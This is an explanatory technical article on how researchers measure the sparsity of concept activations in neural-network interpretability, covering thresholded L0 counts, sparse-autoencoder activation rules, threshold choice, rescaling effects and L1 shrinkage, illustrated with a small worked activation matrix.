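# Measuring the sparsity of concept activations: thresholded counts, L0 and L1 measures, and dictionary size

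## Concept activations and what it means for them to be sparse

A neural network processes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, in a series of layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, called its activations, which the next layer takes as input. Concept-based interpretability re-describes such a list in terms a person can follow. It replaces the several hundred or several thousand raw numbers with a set of concepts, such as "striped fur" or "text in Arabic script", and gives each concept one number, its concept activation, that measures how strongly the concept is present. The description is sparse when only a few concepts are active on any one input and the rest have activations at or near zero.

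Researchers use sparsity as a proxy for how simple a description is, and they usually report it as a single number. They compute this number in different ways, and to understand the differences, we need to know where concept activations come from.

Treating each neuron (each position in the list) as a concept works poorly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features of its data than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. If that is right, we should look for directions, meaning fixed patterns across all the neurons whose strength varies from input to input.

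### From network activations to concept activations

Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreto*, a paper on an open-source library for explaining language models, set out the usual procedure in four steps:

1. Split the network at some layer, run a dataset through the first part and store the activations.
2. Fit a concept model to the stored activations.
3. Give each concept a human-readable label, for example by looking at the inputs that activate it most.
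4. Estimate how much each concept matters for the network's output.

Sparsity belongs to the second step. Researchers can compute it before naming any concepts, so it takes little work to measure, but this also means the score can't be used to judge whether the names make sense.

The concept model has two halves. The encoder turns network activations into concept activations, and the decoder turns concept activations back into (approximate) network activations. The decoder is normally very simple. It holds one direction for each concept, multiplies each direction by that concept's activation and adds up the results:

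a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_K d_K

Here a is the list of network activations on one input, d₁ to d_K are the concept directions, and z₁ to z_K are the concept activations. Some methods add a constant term. The difference between the two sides is the reconstruction error. The dictionary is the full set of concepts with their directions, and the dictionary size K is the number of concepts.

Stacking the lists of concept activations for all N inputs gives the activation matrix Z, with one row per input and one column per concept, and the equation becomes A ≈ ZD. Each row of Z shows which concepts are present on one input, and each column shows which inputs one concept fires on. An input may be a whole image or sentence, but for language models that generate text it is usually a single token, which is a word or a piece of one.

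### Where dictionaries come from

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that the common concept extraction methods all solve this equation by minimising the reconstruction error, and differ only in the constraint they place on the solution. That constraint largely determines how sparse the result is.

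K-means clustering assigns every input to exactly one concept, so each row of Z has a single non-zero entry. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variation in the data as possible. Its concept activations can be negative and are practically never zero. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for statistically independent concept activations, which can also be positive or negative. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every entry in the dictionary and the activation matrix to be zero or positive. Concepts therefore cannot cancel each other, and many entries of Z are zero.

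Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the method behind most current work on language models, where researchers tend to call the concepts "latents" or "features". An SAE is itself a small neural network, trained to reproduce another network's activations. In the version of Bricken and colleagues the encoder is

z = ReLU(W(a − b) + c)

where W is a table of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. That last operation is where the exact zeros come from. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on L1, the sum of the absolute concept activations, which pushes activations down and many of them to zero. Later designs control the count more directly. A TopK SAE, for instance, keeps the k largest activations on each input and discards the rest.

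The dictionaries can be very large. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072 on 8 billion samples of activity from a layer of 512 neurons. With a large dictionary, dozens or hundreds of active concepts can still be a small share of the total. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, evaluates SAEs with 80 or 160 active concepts per input.

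In concept bottleneck models (CBMs), people choose the concepts in advance and label training examples with them. The model first predicts the concepts and then predicts its final answer from those predictions alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020), which gave these models their name, used 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour to tell apart 200 bird species, and ten clinical variables such as bone spurs to grade arthritis in knee x-rays. CBMs are attractive because a radiologist who notices a wrong concept can correct it and see the prediction change.

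Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, point out that a CBM fits the same template as an SAE. Each human-named concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the concept scores form an activation matrix. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, explains that a hard CBM passes on zeros and ones, while a soft CBM passes on probabilities. The sigmoid that produces these probabilities gives values strictly between 0 and 1, so a soft CBM never outputs an exact zero, and a count of non-zero scores would include every concept for every bird. The standard training objective for CBMs also has no term that encourages the model to activate few concepts. The number of active attributes depends on the bird and on the people who wrote the list of attributes.

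### Reasons for wanting sparsity

The simplest reason to want sparse activations is that somebody has to read the description they give. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose five criteria for a good dictionary. Four concern how well concepts match the things they stand for: no duplicates, nothing important missing, one meaning per concept, and no concepts that never fire. The fifth is that few concepts are active on each input. They deliberately keep it separate because a dictionary could satisfy the other four perfectly and still activate thousands of clear, well-named concepts on a single sentence, which is too many for anyone to use as an explanation.

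The other reason to prefer sparsity is that it helps determine which concepts are found. Take a layer with two neurons and a dictionary of three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the network's activations are (1.2, 1.6). They can be described as 1.2 of the first concept plus 1.6 of the second, or as 2.0 of the third concept alone. Both descriptions have zero reconstruction error, but the second is sparser. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without sparsity, one can rotate the directions and reconstruct the activations equally well. If inputs tend to activate one concept at a time, however, most rotations make the description less sparse, so the data determine one set of directions. The book also warns that too much sparsity discards information.

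If each concept is active on few inputs, those inputs are also more likely to have something nameable in common. One concept that Bricken and colleagues examined responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the concept is active. Arabic script's share of these active tokens rises with activation strength, from 25% where the concept is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5.

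Sparsity does not guarantee this kind of specificity, however. The same researchers also trained language models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, and the neurons still mixed unrelated meanings. They explain why with a small calculation. Suppose there are four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct next word, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can give the correct word a probability of 1 in that situation, but must split its probability evenly among three words in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. This calculation applies to the training loss of language models. SAEs train on squared error, which does not create the same incentive to mix meanings.

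There is some evidence that sparser methods help users. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) showed language models, acting as users, concept explanations of a text classifier and had them predict its outputs. NMF did best overall, SAEs and ICA tied for second, and PCA and the closely related singular value decomposition came last, doing worse than giving no explanation. The paper attributes the success of NMF and SAEs to their sparse, positive activations, which is plausible, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of sparsity. ICA requires neither property and did as well as the SAEs, and the simulated users saw only concepts above an importance cutoff, which shortened the list for every method.

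### Faithfulness and stability

Sparsity is only one desirable property of a set of concepts. *Concept Explanation Metrics*, a page of the Interpreto library's documentation, lists three. The concepts should be faithful to the network's activations, which researchers often check through reconstruction error. They should have low complexity, which includes sparsity. They should also be stable, so that training again with a different random seed or a different slice of the data gives much the same dictionary. Researchers can measure stability by finding the best pairing between the concepts of two dictionaries and comparing the directions within each pair.

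Improving one of these properties can worsen another, as the 2023 comparison by Fel and colleagues illustrates. The figures below are for ResNet50, an image classifier. Lower is better in the first and last columns.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Fraction inactive | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

K-means is by far the sparsest and has the worst reconstruction. With one concept per image it has no way to describe a picture that contains both a dog and a ball. (The paper's text defines the middle column as the share of non-zero activations. Since K-means has exactly one active concept per input, 0.95 can only be a share of zeros.)

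SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately than older methods at the same sparsity, but the concepts they learn are less stable. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports this gain in accuracy on four large vision models. When Fel, Lubana and colleagues retrained a TopK SAE for that paper and changed only the random seed, the average similarity between matched concepts was around 0.5, where 1 means identical. They write that, as a first approximation, half the concepts survive and the other half are new. A sparsity score would not reveal this instability, because a TopK SAE has the same limit on active concepts in every run.

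Low reconstruction error also has limits as a measure of concept quality. According to *FACE* (2025), NMF favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, which may not be the ones the model relies on for its decisions, even when the resulting concepts look meaningful to people. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with key components frozen at random values reconstruct activations well and score about as high on automated interpretability tests as fully trained ones.

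### A running example

The activation matrix below has N = 4 inputs and K = 5 concepts. Matrices used in practice are far larger, but this one is large enough for the measures to give conflicting results.

| | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 | Concept 4 | Concept 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
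| Input 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Two entries, 0.03 on input 1 and 0.02 on input 3, are much smaller than the same concept's activations on other inputs. They might be weak but real traces of the concept or noise from the encoder, and we can't tell which from the matrix alone. Concept 5 is dead on these four inputs, meaning it never activates, though another input might activate it.

How sparse this matrix is depends first on what counts as active. Eight of the twenty entries are non-zero, but only six are active if we ignore the two tiny values. Interpreto's *Concepts Sparsity Metrics* counts an activation as active only if its absolute value exceeds a threshold, epsilon.

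We must also decide whether a sparsity measure should depend on the size of the remaining activations. If we ignore the tiny value, inputs 1 and 4 each have one active concept, so a count gives 1 for both. Their activations are 2.0 and 0.4, so a measure that adds up activations gives input 1 a value five times that of input 4.

The figure also depends on the denominator. Dividing the six active entries by the four inputs gives 1.5 active concepts per input, while dividing by all twenty entries gives 30%. Removing the dead concept from the dictionary leaves sixteen entries and raises the percentage to 37.5%, although the description of every input stays the same.

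Finally, measured sparsity depends on what one averages over and whether one averages before or after applying the threshold. *CASL* (2026), a paper on image-generating diffusion models, uses a "dimension activation ratio" that first averages each concept's activations over all inputs and then counts the share of concepts whose average exceeds a threshold. In the example, the five averages are 0.725, 0.38, 0.2325, 0.275 and 0. Four of the five exceed a threshold of 0.1, so the ratio is 80%. Only 30% of the individual entries exceed the same threshold.

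## Counting active concepts with a threshold

The most direct way to measure sparsity is to count. For each input, count the concepts whose activation differs from zero, then average the counts over all inputs. The result is L0:

L0 = (1/N) Σᵢ #{j : |zᵢⱼ| > 0}

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of concept j on input i, N is the number of inputs, and #{…} stands for the number of concepts that meet the condition in the braces. The thresholded count replaces the zero with a small positive number, ε (epsilon):

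L0(ε) = (1/N) Σᵢ #{j : |zᵢⱼ| > ε}

In the running example, the four inputs have 2, 2, 3 and 1 active concepts when ε is 0, so L0 is 8/4 = 2.0. When ε is 0.1, the entries 0.03 and 0.02 no longer count as active, so the counts become 1, 2, 2 and 1, and L0(0.1) is 1.5.

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) instead defines L0 as the number of zeros, so a higher value means a sparser description. For the same matrix, this gives 3.0 zeros per input, or 3.5 entries per input at or below a threshold of 0.1.

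The absolute value in the formula suits PCA concepts, because an activation of −2 contributes as much to the reconstruction as one of +2, so both should count. With a similarity score, however, a strongly negative value usually means that the concept is absent, so only values above +ε should count.

L0 counts an activation of 0.0001 the same as an activation of 100. Hurley and Rickard conclude that it is unusable on noisy data, because noise turns zeros into small nonzero numbers. They also have reservations about the thresholded count, because the result depends on the threshold ε. How much these problems matter in practice depends on whether the concept method produces exact zeros.

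### Activation rules that produce exact zeros

An SAE's encoder first computes a pre-activation for each concept, which is a weighted sum of the network's activations plus an offset and can be any number. An activation rule then decides which pre-activations survive and sets the rest to zero. We have already met ReLU, which keeps those above zero, and TopK, which keeps the k largest on each input. Two other rules are common:

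- JumpReLU keeps a pre-activation if it exceeds a positive threshold θⱼ, which the SAE learns separately for each concept.
- BatchTopK pools the pre-activations from a batch of n inputs and keeps the n × k largest.

Suppose a dictionary of five concepts has pre-activations of 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.4 on input A, and 0.8, 0.05, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.6 on input B. The rules then give these counts:

| Rule | Active on A | Active on B | L0 |
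|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds at 1.0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

All four rules produce exact zeros, so SAE researchers usually set ε to 0. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that trains SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 known features, counts a concept as firing whenever its activation is above zero. It compares the SAE's L0 with the true number of features per sample, and it scores each concept as a yes-or-no detector of its best-matching feature. A false activation of 0.001 therefore lowers the detection score as much as one of 10.

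ReLU is prone to these false activations. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) explains why with a toy model in which a concept's pre-activation is high when the concept is present, and low but not always negative when it is absent. ReLU lets the small positive values through. The SAE could remove them by lowering the offset, but this would also lower the real activations. In the running example, lowering every pre-activation by 0.1 would turn 0.03 into zero, but also 2.0 into 1.9. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.1 removes the 0.03 and leaves 2.0 unchanged.

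So a JumpReLU SAE has a built-in threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues write its L0 on one input as a sum of step functions, one per concept, each equal to 1 if the concept's pre-activation exceeds θⱼ and 0 otherwise. This is the thresholded count above, but applied to pre-activations and with a separate ε for each concept.

The training objective determines those thresholds. It adds the squared reconstruction error to λ times L0, where λ is a weight the researcher chooses. Slightly raising a concept's threshold removes its weakest activations, which lowers the L0 term by λ for each one but usually makes the reconstruction worse. The threshold settles where the two effects balance. A concept therefore counts as active when its activation reduces the squared error by at least λ.

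The count changes in jumps, so ordinary gradient descent cannot determine which way to move a threshold. The paper instead estimates the gradient from the pre-activations within a narrow window around the threshold.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes the Gated SAE, which separates the decision to activate a concept from the estimate of its strength. With shared weights, a Gated SAE is equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE.

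TopK has no fixed threshold separating active from inactive concepts, because whether it keeps a concept depends on the other concepts' pre-activations. In the table above, it drops a pre-activation of 0.9 on input A, where two others are larger, and keeps one of 0.05 on input B. The count is also nearly uninformative, because L0 is k on practically every input, however simple or complex. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, add a ReLU after the TopK step to rule out negative activations, but report that it makes no visible difference to training because the k largest pre-activations are almost always positive.

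BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active concepts per token. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) found that a BatchTopK SAE activated a single concept on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the low counts came from the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), which applies the method to a model that designs molecules, includes an automatic test that the mean L0 of every batch equals k (64 in that paper).

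This guarantee applies to training. Selecting across a batch makes each input's active concepts depend on the other inputs in the batch, which is undesirable when the SAE is in use. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold after training. They take the smallest positive activation in each of a number of batches, average these values, and set every activation below the average to zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes this as a JumpReLU with one global threshold. L0 on new data can then differ from k, so it is worth measuring again.

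Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, group JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK as "hard-masking" methods that allow exactly K active concepts. That is accurate for TopK, but the other two let the number vary from input to input. Chaudhry et al. also note that the number of active components is usually a design choice in interpretability, whereas in classical signal processing it is an unknown property of the data. An L0 of 64 from an SAE with k set to 64 therefore reflects that setting and is not a finding about the network.

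Researchers also choose the L0 of a JumpReLU SAE, but indirectly, by adjusting λ. Bussmann and colleagues searched for values of λ that would give JumpReLU SAEs for GPT-2 Small (an early language model) close to 16, 32 and 64 active concepts, and arrived at 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008.

### Activations that are rarely zero

Other concept methods, such as principal components and the sigmoid scores of soft concept bottleneck models, have no rule that sets activations to zero. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports an average L1 of 11.69 for sigmoid scores and treats each list of activations as scaled to a Euclidean length of 1. Such a list with m non-zero entries has an L1 of at most √m, so an average of 11.69 requires at least 137 non-zero concepts per image on average.

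Image-text similarities have the same problem. CLIP is a model that turns images and text into lists of numbers, placing matching pairs close together. One can score a photograph for the concept "striped fur" by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) uses such scores and then rescales each concept so that its lowest score on the training images becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Only the training images with the lowest score for a concept get an exact zero, so almost every concept counts as "active" on almost every image.

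A positive threshold shortens the list of active concepts, but the list may still be long. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) use a vocabulary of 4,751 concepts. For each image, they multiply a concept's activation on the image by its activation on a class name, and count the concept as active if the product exceeds 0.01. They find an average of 490 active concepts per image, with a median of 190.

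In the same paper, removing the single most influential concept lowers the model's score for the class by 0.031 on average, so the 0.01 threshold is about a third of what the strongest concept typically contributes. By this rough check, most of the concepts above the threshold are not noise, and the description is dense. Ozdemir and colleagues accept this but argue that sparsity is unnecessary, because a user can read just the top few concepts. Their test partly supports this argument. Removing the top ten concepts changes the predicted class for 16.9% of images, compared with 1.4% for ten random concepts. The top ten therefore matter, but in most cases the remaining concepts are enough to produce the same prediction.

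Activations can also be extremely concentrated without ever being exactly zero. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) trains an autoencoder without a sparsity-inducing activation rule and examines a concept that responds to possessive pronouns such as "their" and "her". Of 128,000 sampled activations, 99% have a magnitude below 0.00002. This concept would count as active on nearly every token with ε at 0, but on only 1% of tokens with ε at 0.00002. The paper reports that other concepts in the same autoencoder look similar.

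A model can learn to set some of these scores to exactly zero. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) pairs each CLIP similarity with a learned on/off switch and uses a training penalty to push most switches towards off. Concepts that are switched off have an activation of exactly zero, and the strength of the penalty controls how many concepts are switched off.

### Ways to choose the threshold

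When the method does not supply zeros, somebody has to choose ε. The options differ mainly in what they assume about small activations.

The most cautious choice is a numerical tolerance, a value such as 0.000001 that excludes only rounding errors. This treats every activation that a computer can reliably distinguish from zero as real. In the running example, it leaves L0 at 2.0. *The Deepfake Detective* (2025) uses a small tolerance in this way to find which concepts in an SAE are active on at least one image. A tolerance works well if the true activations are either zero or clearly above it, but it does not help with sigmoid scores or CLIP similarities.

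Using the same cut-off for every concept, such as 0.1, assumes that activations are comparable across concepts, so that 0.1 for "striped fur" means about as much as 0.1 for "text in Arabic script". This is reasonable for well-calibrated probabilities, which share a scale. It is much less obviously reasonable for SAE activations and similarity scores, because some concepts typically produce larger values than others.

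Setting each concept's threshold to a share of its maximum can correct for such differences. With a share of 10%, the thresholds for the first four concepts in the running example are 0.2, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.11, and L0 is again 1.5. With a share of 50%, L0 falls to 1.25 because concept 1's activation of 0.9 on input 3 is less than half its maximum of 2.0. Concept 3's activation of 0.4 still counts because its maximum is only 0.5. Whether this method is an improvement depends on how well a concept's maximum represents its activation when fully present. A single extreme input can raise the maximum and make the concept look inactive everywhere else. The maximum also tends to grow with more data, so the count can fall just because the dataset got larger.

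Gao and colleagues apply a relative rule of this kind on a smaller scale. To find which words trigger a concept, they shorten a text step by step and count the concept as active while it keeps at least half of its original strength. The min-max scaling in *CHOQOLATE* leads to a similar rule, since a cut-off of 0.5 on the rescaled scores is halfway between a concept's lowest and highest training scores.

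A quantile sets the threshold by rank. If we keep the largest 25% of all entries in the running example, we keep five of the twenty, and L0 is 1.25. But we would get 1.25 for any matrix of this size without ties, so it doesn't measure sparsity. A quantile is only informative if it comes from a separate reference set. For example, we could set each concept's threshold at the 98th percentile of its activations on inputs known not to contain it. This assumes that we have such inputs and that they resemble the inputs whose active concepts we want to count. Even then, 2% of the activations on inputs without the concept will exceed the threshold. In a dictionary of 10,000 concepts, that is up to 200 false activations per input.

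With labelled data, a researcher can tune the threshold directly. People mark which inputs contain the concept, and the researcher picks the threshold that best separates those inputs from the rest. Suppose they find concept 3 only in inputs 2 and 4. Any threshold from 0.03 up to just below 0.4 then separates the two groups perfectly, and the 0.03 on input 1 was noise. If they also find the concept in input 1, the threshold has to be below 0.03. The matrix alone cannot show which case holds. However, tuning requires labels for every concept, and most SAE concepts have none because nobody knew in advance what they would be. The best threshold also depends on the goal, since a researcher who mainly wants to avoid false alarms will choose a higher value than one who wants to miss nothing.

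### How rescaling changes the count

Another weakness of a positive fixed threshold is that the count depends on the units of the activations. If we divide every activation in the running example by ten and make every concept direction ten times as long, the products zⱼdⱼ stay the same, and so does the reconstruction. But only three entries now exceed 0.1, so L0(0.1) falls from 1.5 to 0.75. If we multiply the activations by ten instead, all eight non-zero entries exceed 0.1, and L0(0.1) rises to 2.0. With ε at 0, L0 is 2.0 in all three cases.

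One of Hurley and Rickard's criteria for a good sparsity measure is that multiplying every entry by the same positive constant should not change the result. A count with a fixed threshold fails this test. With a threshold of 1.5, the list (0, 1, 3, 5) has two active entries, but doubling it to (0, 2, 6, 10) gives three.

SAEs can drift in this way. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that one can scale down an SAE's encoder and scale up its decoder without changing the number of active concepts or the output. They raise this as a problem for the L1 penalty, which training could reduce without making the SAE sparser, but a fixed ε has the same flaw. The usual remedy is to require every concept direction to have length 1. Alternatively, one can multiply each activation by the length of its direction before comparing it with ε.

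Thresholds are not comparable across networks even when every concept direction has length 1, because the networks' activations also differ in size. Gao and colleagues scale each vector of network activations to length 1 before training. The artificial activation vectors in *SynthSAEBench* have an average length of 28, chosen to match a layer of a small language model. A concept activation of 0.1 is therefore a tenth of the vector's length in the first case and less than half a percent of the average length in the second. Anyone who reports a thresholded count should also report how they scaled the activations.

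### How much weak activations tell us

Choosing a threshold would be easier if we knew whether weak activations mean anything. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied this using image and text datasets in which people had marked the parts that contain a concept, such as the pixels that show a car or the words that express joy. They ran these through three models: CLIP, a text embedding model from the Qwen family, and a version of Llama that handles both images and text.

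Each model splits its input into tokens, which are small patches for images. A token's concept activation is the dot product of its network activations with a concept direction. The directions came from several methods, including averaging the activations of tokens that contain the concept, training a linear classifier, clustering, and taking concepts from an SAE.

They then compared activations on tokens that contain the concept with activations on tokens from inputs where it is absent. The activations for the absent group had a roughly bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, so with a threshold of zero, about half of these tokens would count as active, or nearly all of them if one uses absolute values. The two groups overlapped heavily. Even at the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens that contained a concept had activations above the 98th percentile of the absent group. The clear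 signal came from a small number of very high activations, which they call SuperActivators, and most images that contained a concept had at least one.

The researchers then tested whether these high activations are enough to detect a concept. Their detector marks a concept as present if the highest activation among an input's tokens reaches a threshold. They tuned the threshold for each concept on separate labelled data and measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found. With linear-classifier directions in Llama, the detector beat the strongest alternative on all six main datasets. The alternatives included averaging over all tokens and prompting the model directly. The smallest gain was on OpenSurfaces, a collection of photographs with labelled surfaces (0.51 to 0.57), and the largest was on COCO, a collection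 of everyday scenes (0.69 to 0.83).

To find the best threshold, they varied the share of tokens containing the concept that would exceed it. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5 to 10% of these tokens exceeded the threshold. Lower thresholds captured more of these tokens but also more noise. A detector with the share fixed at 10% for every concept still beat the strongest alternative on seven of eight datasets.

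The paper also suggests why the signal concentrates in so few tokens. Some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, read a concept direction and write back along the same direction. The paper proves that, in an idealised setting, such a head multiplies the gap between two tokens' activations by a factor greater than 1. If the distribution already has a longer tail on the high side, gaps near the top grow fastest. Consistent with this, removing such heads shrank the gap between the highest and middling activations more than removing random heads did in 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model.

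A sparsity count need not be limited to the top 5 to 10% of activations. The detector judges whether a concept appears anywhere in an input by taking the maximum over many tokens, so one false alarm is enough to give the wrong answer. Suppose each token without the concept has a 2% chance of exceeding the threshold. If an image has 100 such tokens and they are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Neighbouring patches resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower. A count of active concepts per token does not multiply errors in this way, so it can use a lower threshold. The strict threshold would also count the concept as inactive on at least 90% of the tokens where people had marked it as present.

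The finding also does not apply to SAE concepts, for which Goldberg and colleagues found that detection was about equally good whichever share they used. They suggest that SAE training already removes much of the noise. The original finding is therefore most relevant to dot products and similarity scores, where a small positive value is weak evidence that the concept is present.

Weak SAE activations are still less reliable than strong ones. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, note that many SAE concepts are interpretable only at high activations. They trained SAEs whose activations can only be 0 or 1, which makes the count the same for every ε from 0 up to 1. The concepts became easier to interpret, but reconstruction got worse and there were more uninterpretable concepts that fire extremely often. After adjusting for how often concepts fire,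 ordinary SAEs were slightly more interpretable than binary ones.

Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs, which set small activations to zero, have fewer spurious activations than ReLU SAEs. They described each concept with simple text patterns and checked how many of its activations the patterns covered. Coverage was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK at a similar L0, while precision was only slightly lower.

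Weak activations are less reliable than strong ones, but they still carry information. Even where the Arabic-script concept from *Towards Monosemanticity* is barely active, Arabic script is almost 200 times as common as in the training data overall. A threshold that discards these weak activations makes the concept look cleaner but loses that information.

### Plotting the count against the threshold

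Since no single threshold is right for every purpose, it is best to compute the count for many values of ε and plot the result. This costs almost nothing once the activation matrix exists. The running example gives:

| ε | L0(ε) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.025 | 1.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.45 | 1.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.75 |

The count is 1.5 for every ε from 0.03 to just below 0.4. A flat stretch like this means that few activations lie in that range, so the choice of ε within it hardly matters. Flat stretches are easiest to see when the count is plotted with ε on a logarithmic axis. If the curve slopes steadily instead, there is no natural gap between weak and strong activations, and any single count is somewhat arbitrary.

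A threshold can also be chosen from the bend in a curve. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) treats an SAE concept as absent when its encoder direction is close enough to perpendicular to the network's activations. For JumpReLU SAEs, it uses the learned thresholds to decide what is close enough. For other SAEs, it plots how many directions would count as nearly perpendicular at each tolerance and picks an angular tolerance of 0.1 from the bend. It calls this a "pragmatic threshold".

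Plotting is especially important when comparing dictionaries, because their curves can cross. For example, if a second dictionary has seven non-zero activations on the same four inputs, and all seven are above 1, its L0 is 1.75 at both ε = 0 and ε = 0.1. It is sparser than the running example at the first threshold (1.75 against 2.0) and less sparse at the second (1.75 against 1.5). Reporting only one of these thresholds could make either dictionary look sparser, depending on which one is chosen.

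The same plot should show the reconstruction error. Raising ε in the formula changes only the count, because the decoder still receives all the small activations. A paper could then report a low count and a low error that depends on activations it did not count. The error should therefore be recomputed with every activation at or below ε set to zero.

Gao and colleagues varied the threshold in trained SAEs by replacing the activation rule with a JumpReLU. For ReLU SAEs, training with a light L1 penalty and applying a threshold afterwards was sometimes better than training with a heavier penalty that gives a similar L0. TopK SAEs tolerated a higher threshold than the one they had trained with, but not a much lower one, because once noticeably more than k concepts were active, the additional activations made the reconstruction worse.

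## Measures that use the size of activations: L1, Hoyer, Gini and entropy

A count gives an activation of 2.0 the same weight as one of 0.5, and its value can depend heavily on the threshold. L1 instead adds up the sizes of the activations, so larger ones count for more. The Hoyer measure, the Gini index and entropy also use the sizes, but they measure how unevenly the total is spread over the concepts.

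### L1 as a training penalty

As a formula, L1 on one input is:

L1 = |z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_K|

Training usually minimises L1 in place of L0. For example, *SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026), which splits CLIP's image representations into concepts, states its aim as the fewest possible non-zero activations but minimises L1. L0 changes only when an activation becomes zero or non-zero. If an activation shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4, L0 stays the same but L1 falls by 0.1, so L1 can guide training towards zero in small steps. Hurley and Rickard add that only an exhaustive search is certain to find the description with the lowest L0, whereas standard methods minimise L1 efficiently.

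To see how the penalty creates zeros, take a single concept whose direction has length 1, and suppose that an activation of s (a positive number) would reconstruct the input best. With a penalty weight of λ, training minimises

(s − z)² + λz

The minimum is at z = s − λ/2, or at zero if that number is negative. If λ is 0.2 and the concepts' directions are perpendicular, so that we can treat them separately, activations above 0.1 shrink by 0.1 and the rest become zero. This operation is called soft-thresholding. Gordon and colleagues use an algorithm that alternates between adjusting all activations slightly to reduce the reconstruction error and moving each one a fixed distance towards zero.

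Like lowering a ReLU SAE's offset, this removes weak activations but also makes the strong ones too small, a side effect called shrinkage. Shrinkage distorts weak activations proportionally more than strong ones, since a loss of 0.1 is 20% of 0.5 but 5% of 2.0.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured shrinkage with a test that Gao and colleagues had proposed. Bal built a toy network that squeezes 32 artificial features into eight neurons, and trained an L1 SAE and a TopK SAE on it, each with 128 concepts and about four active per input. For 5,000 new inputs, Bal kept the same active concepts and directions, and searched for the activation sizes that minimised the reconstruction error. In the L1 SAE, the active values rose by 22.5% on average and the error fell by 91%. In the TopK SAE, the error fell by 65%, so its activations were not optimal either, but the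 average size changed by only 0.05% because the increases and decreases roughly cancelled out.

The 22.5% figure comes from one tiny network with a heavy penalty, and there is no reason to expect the same number in a language model. But the direction of the effect is general, because it follows from the formula.

### Why the penalty weight does not determine the count

Researchers who train with an L1 penalty choose its weight, λ, and find out afterwards how many concepts are active. In Bal's toy network, the number of active concepts per input was 14.7 at λ = 0.003, 10.7 at 0.01, 7.9 at 0.03 and 4.4 at 0.1. Raising λ 33-fold therefore cut the count to a little under a third.

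The same weight can also give different counts in different places, partly because the scale of the network's activations varies. If we multiply all the activations by ten, the squared error of an equivalent solution grows 100-fold but its L1 grows only tenfold, so the penalty is a tenth as strong relative to the error.

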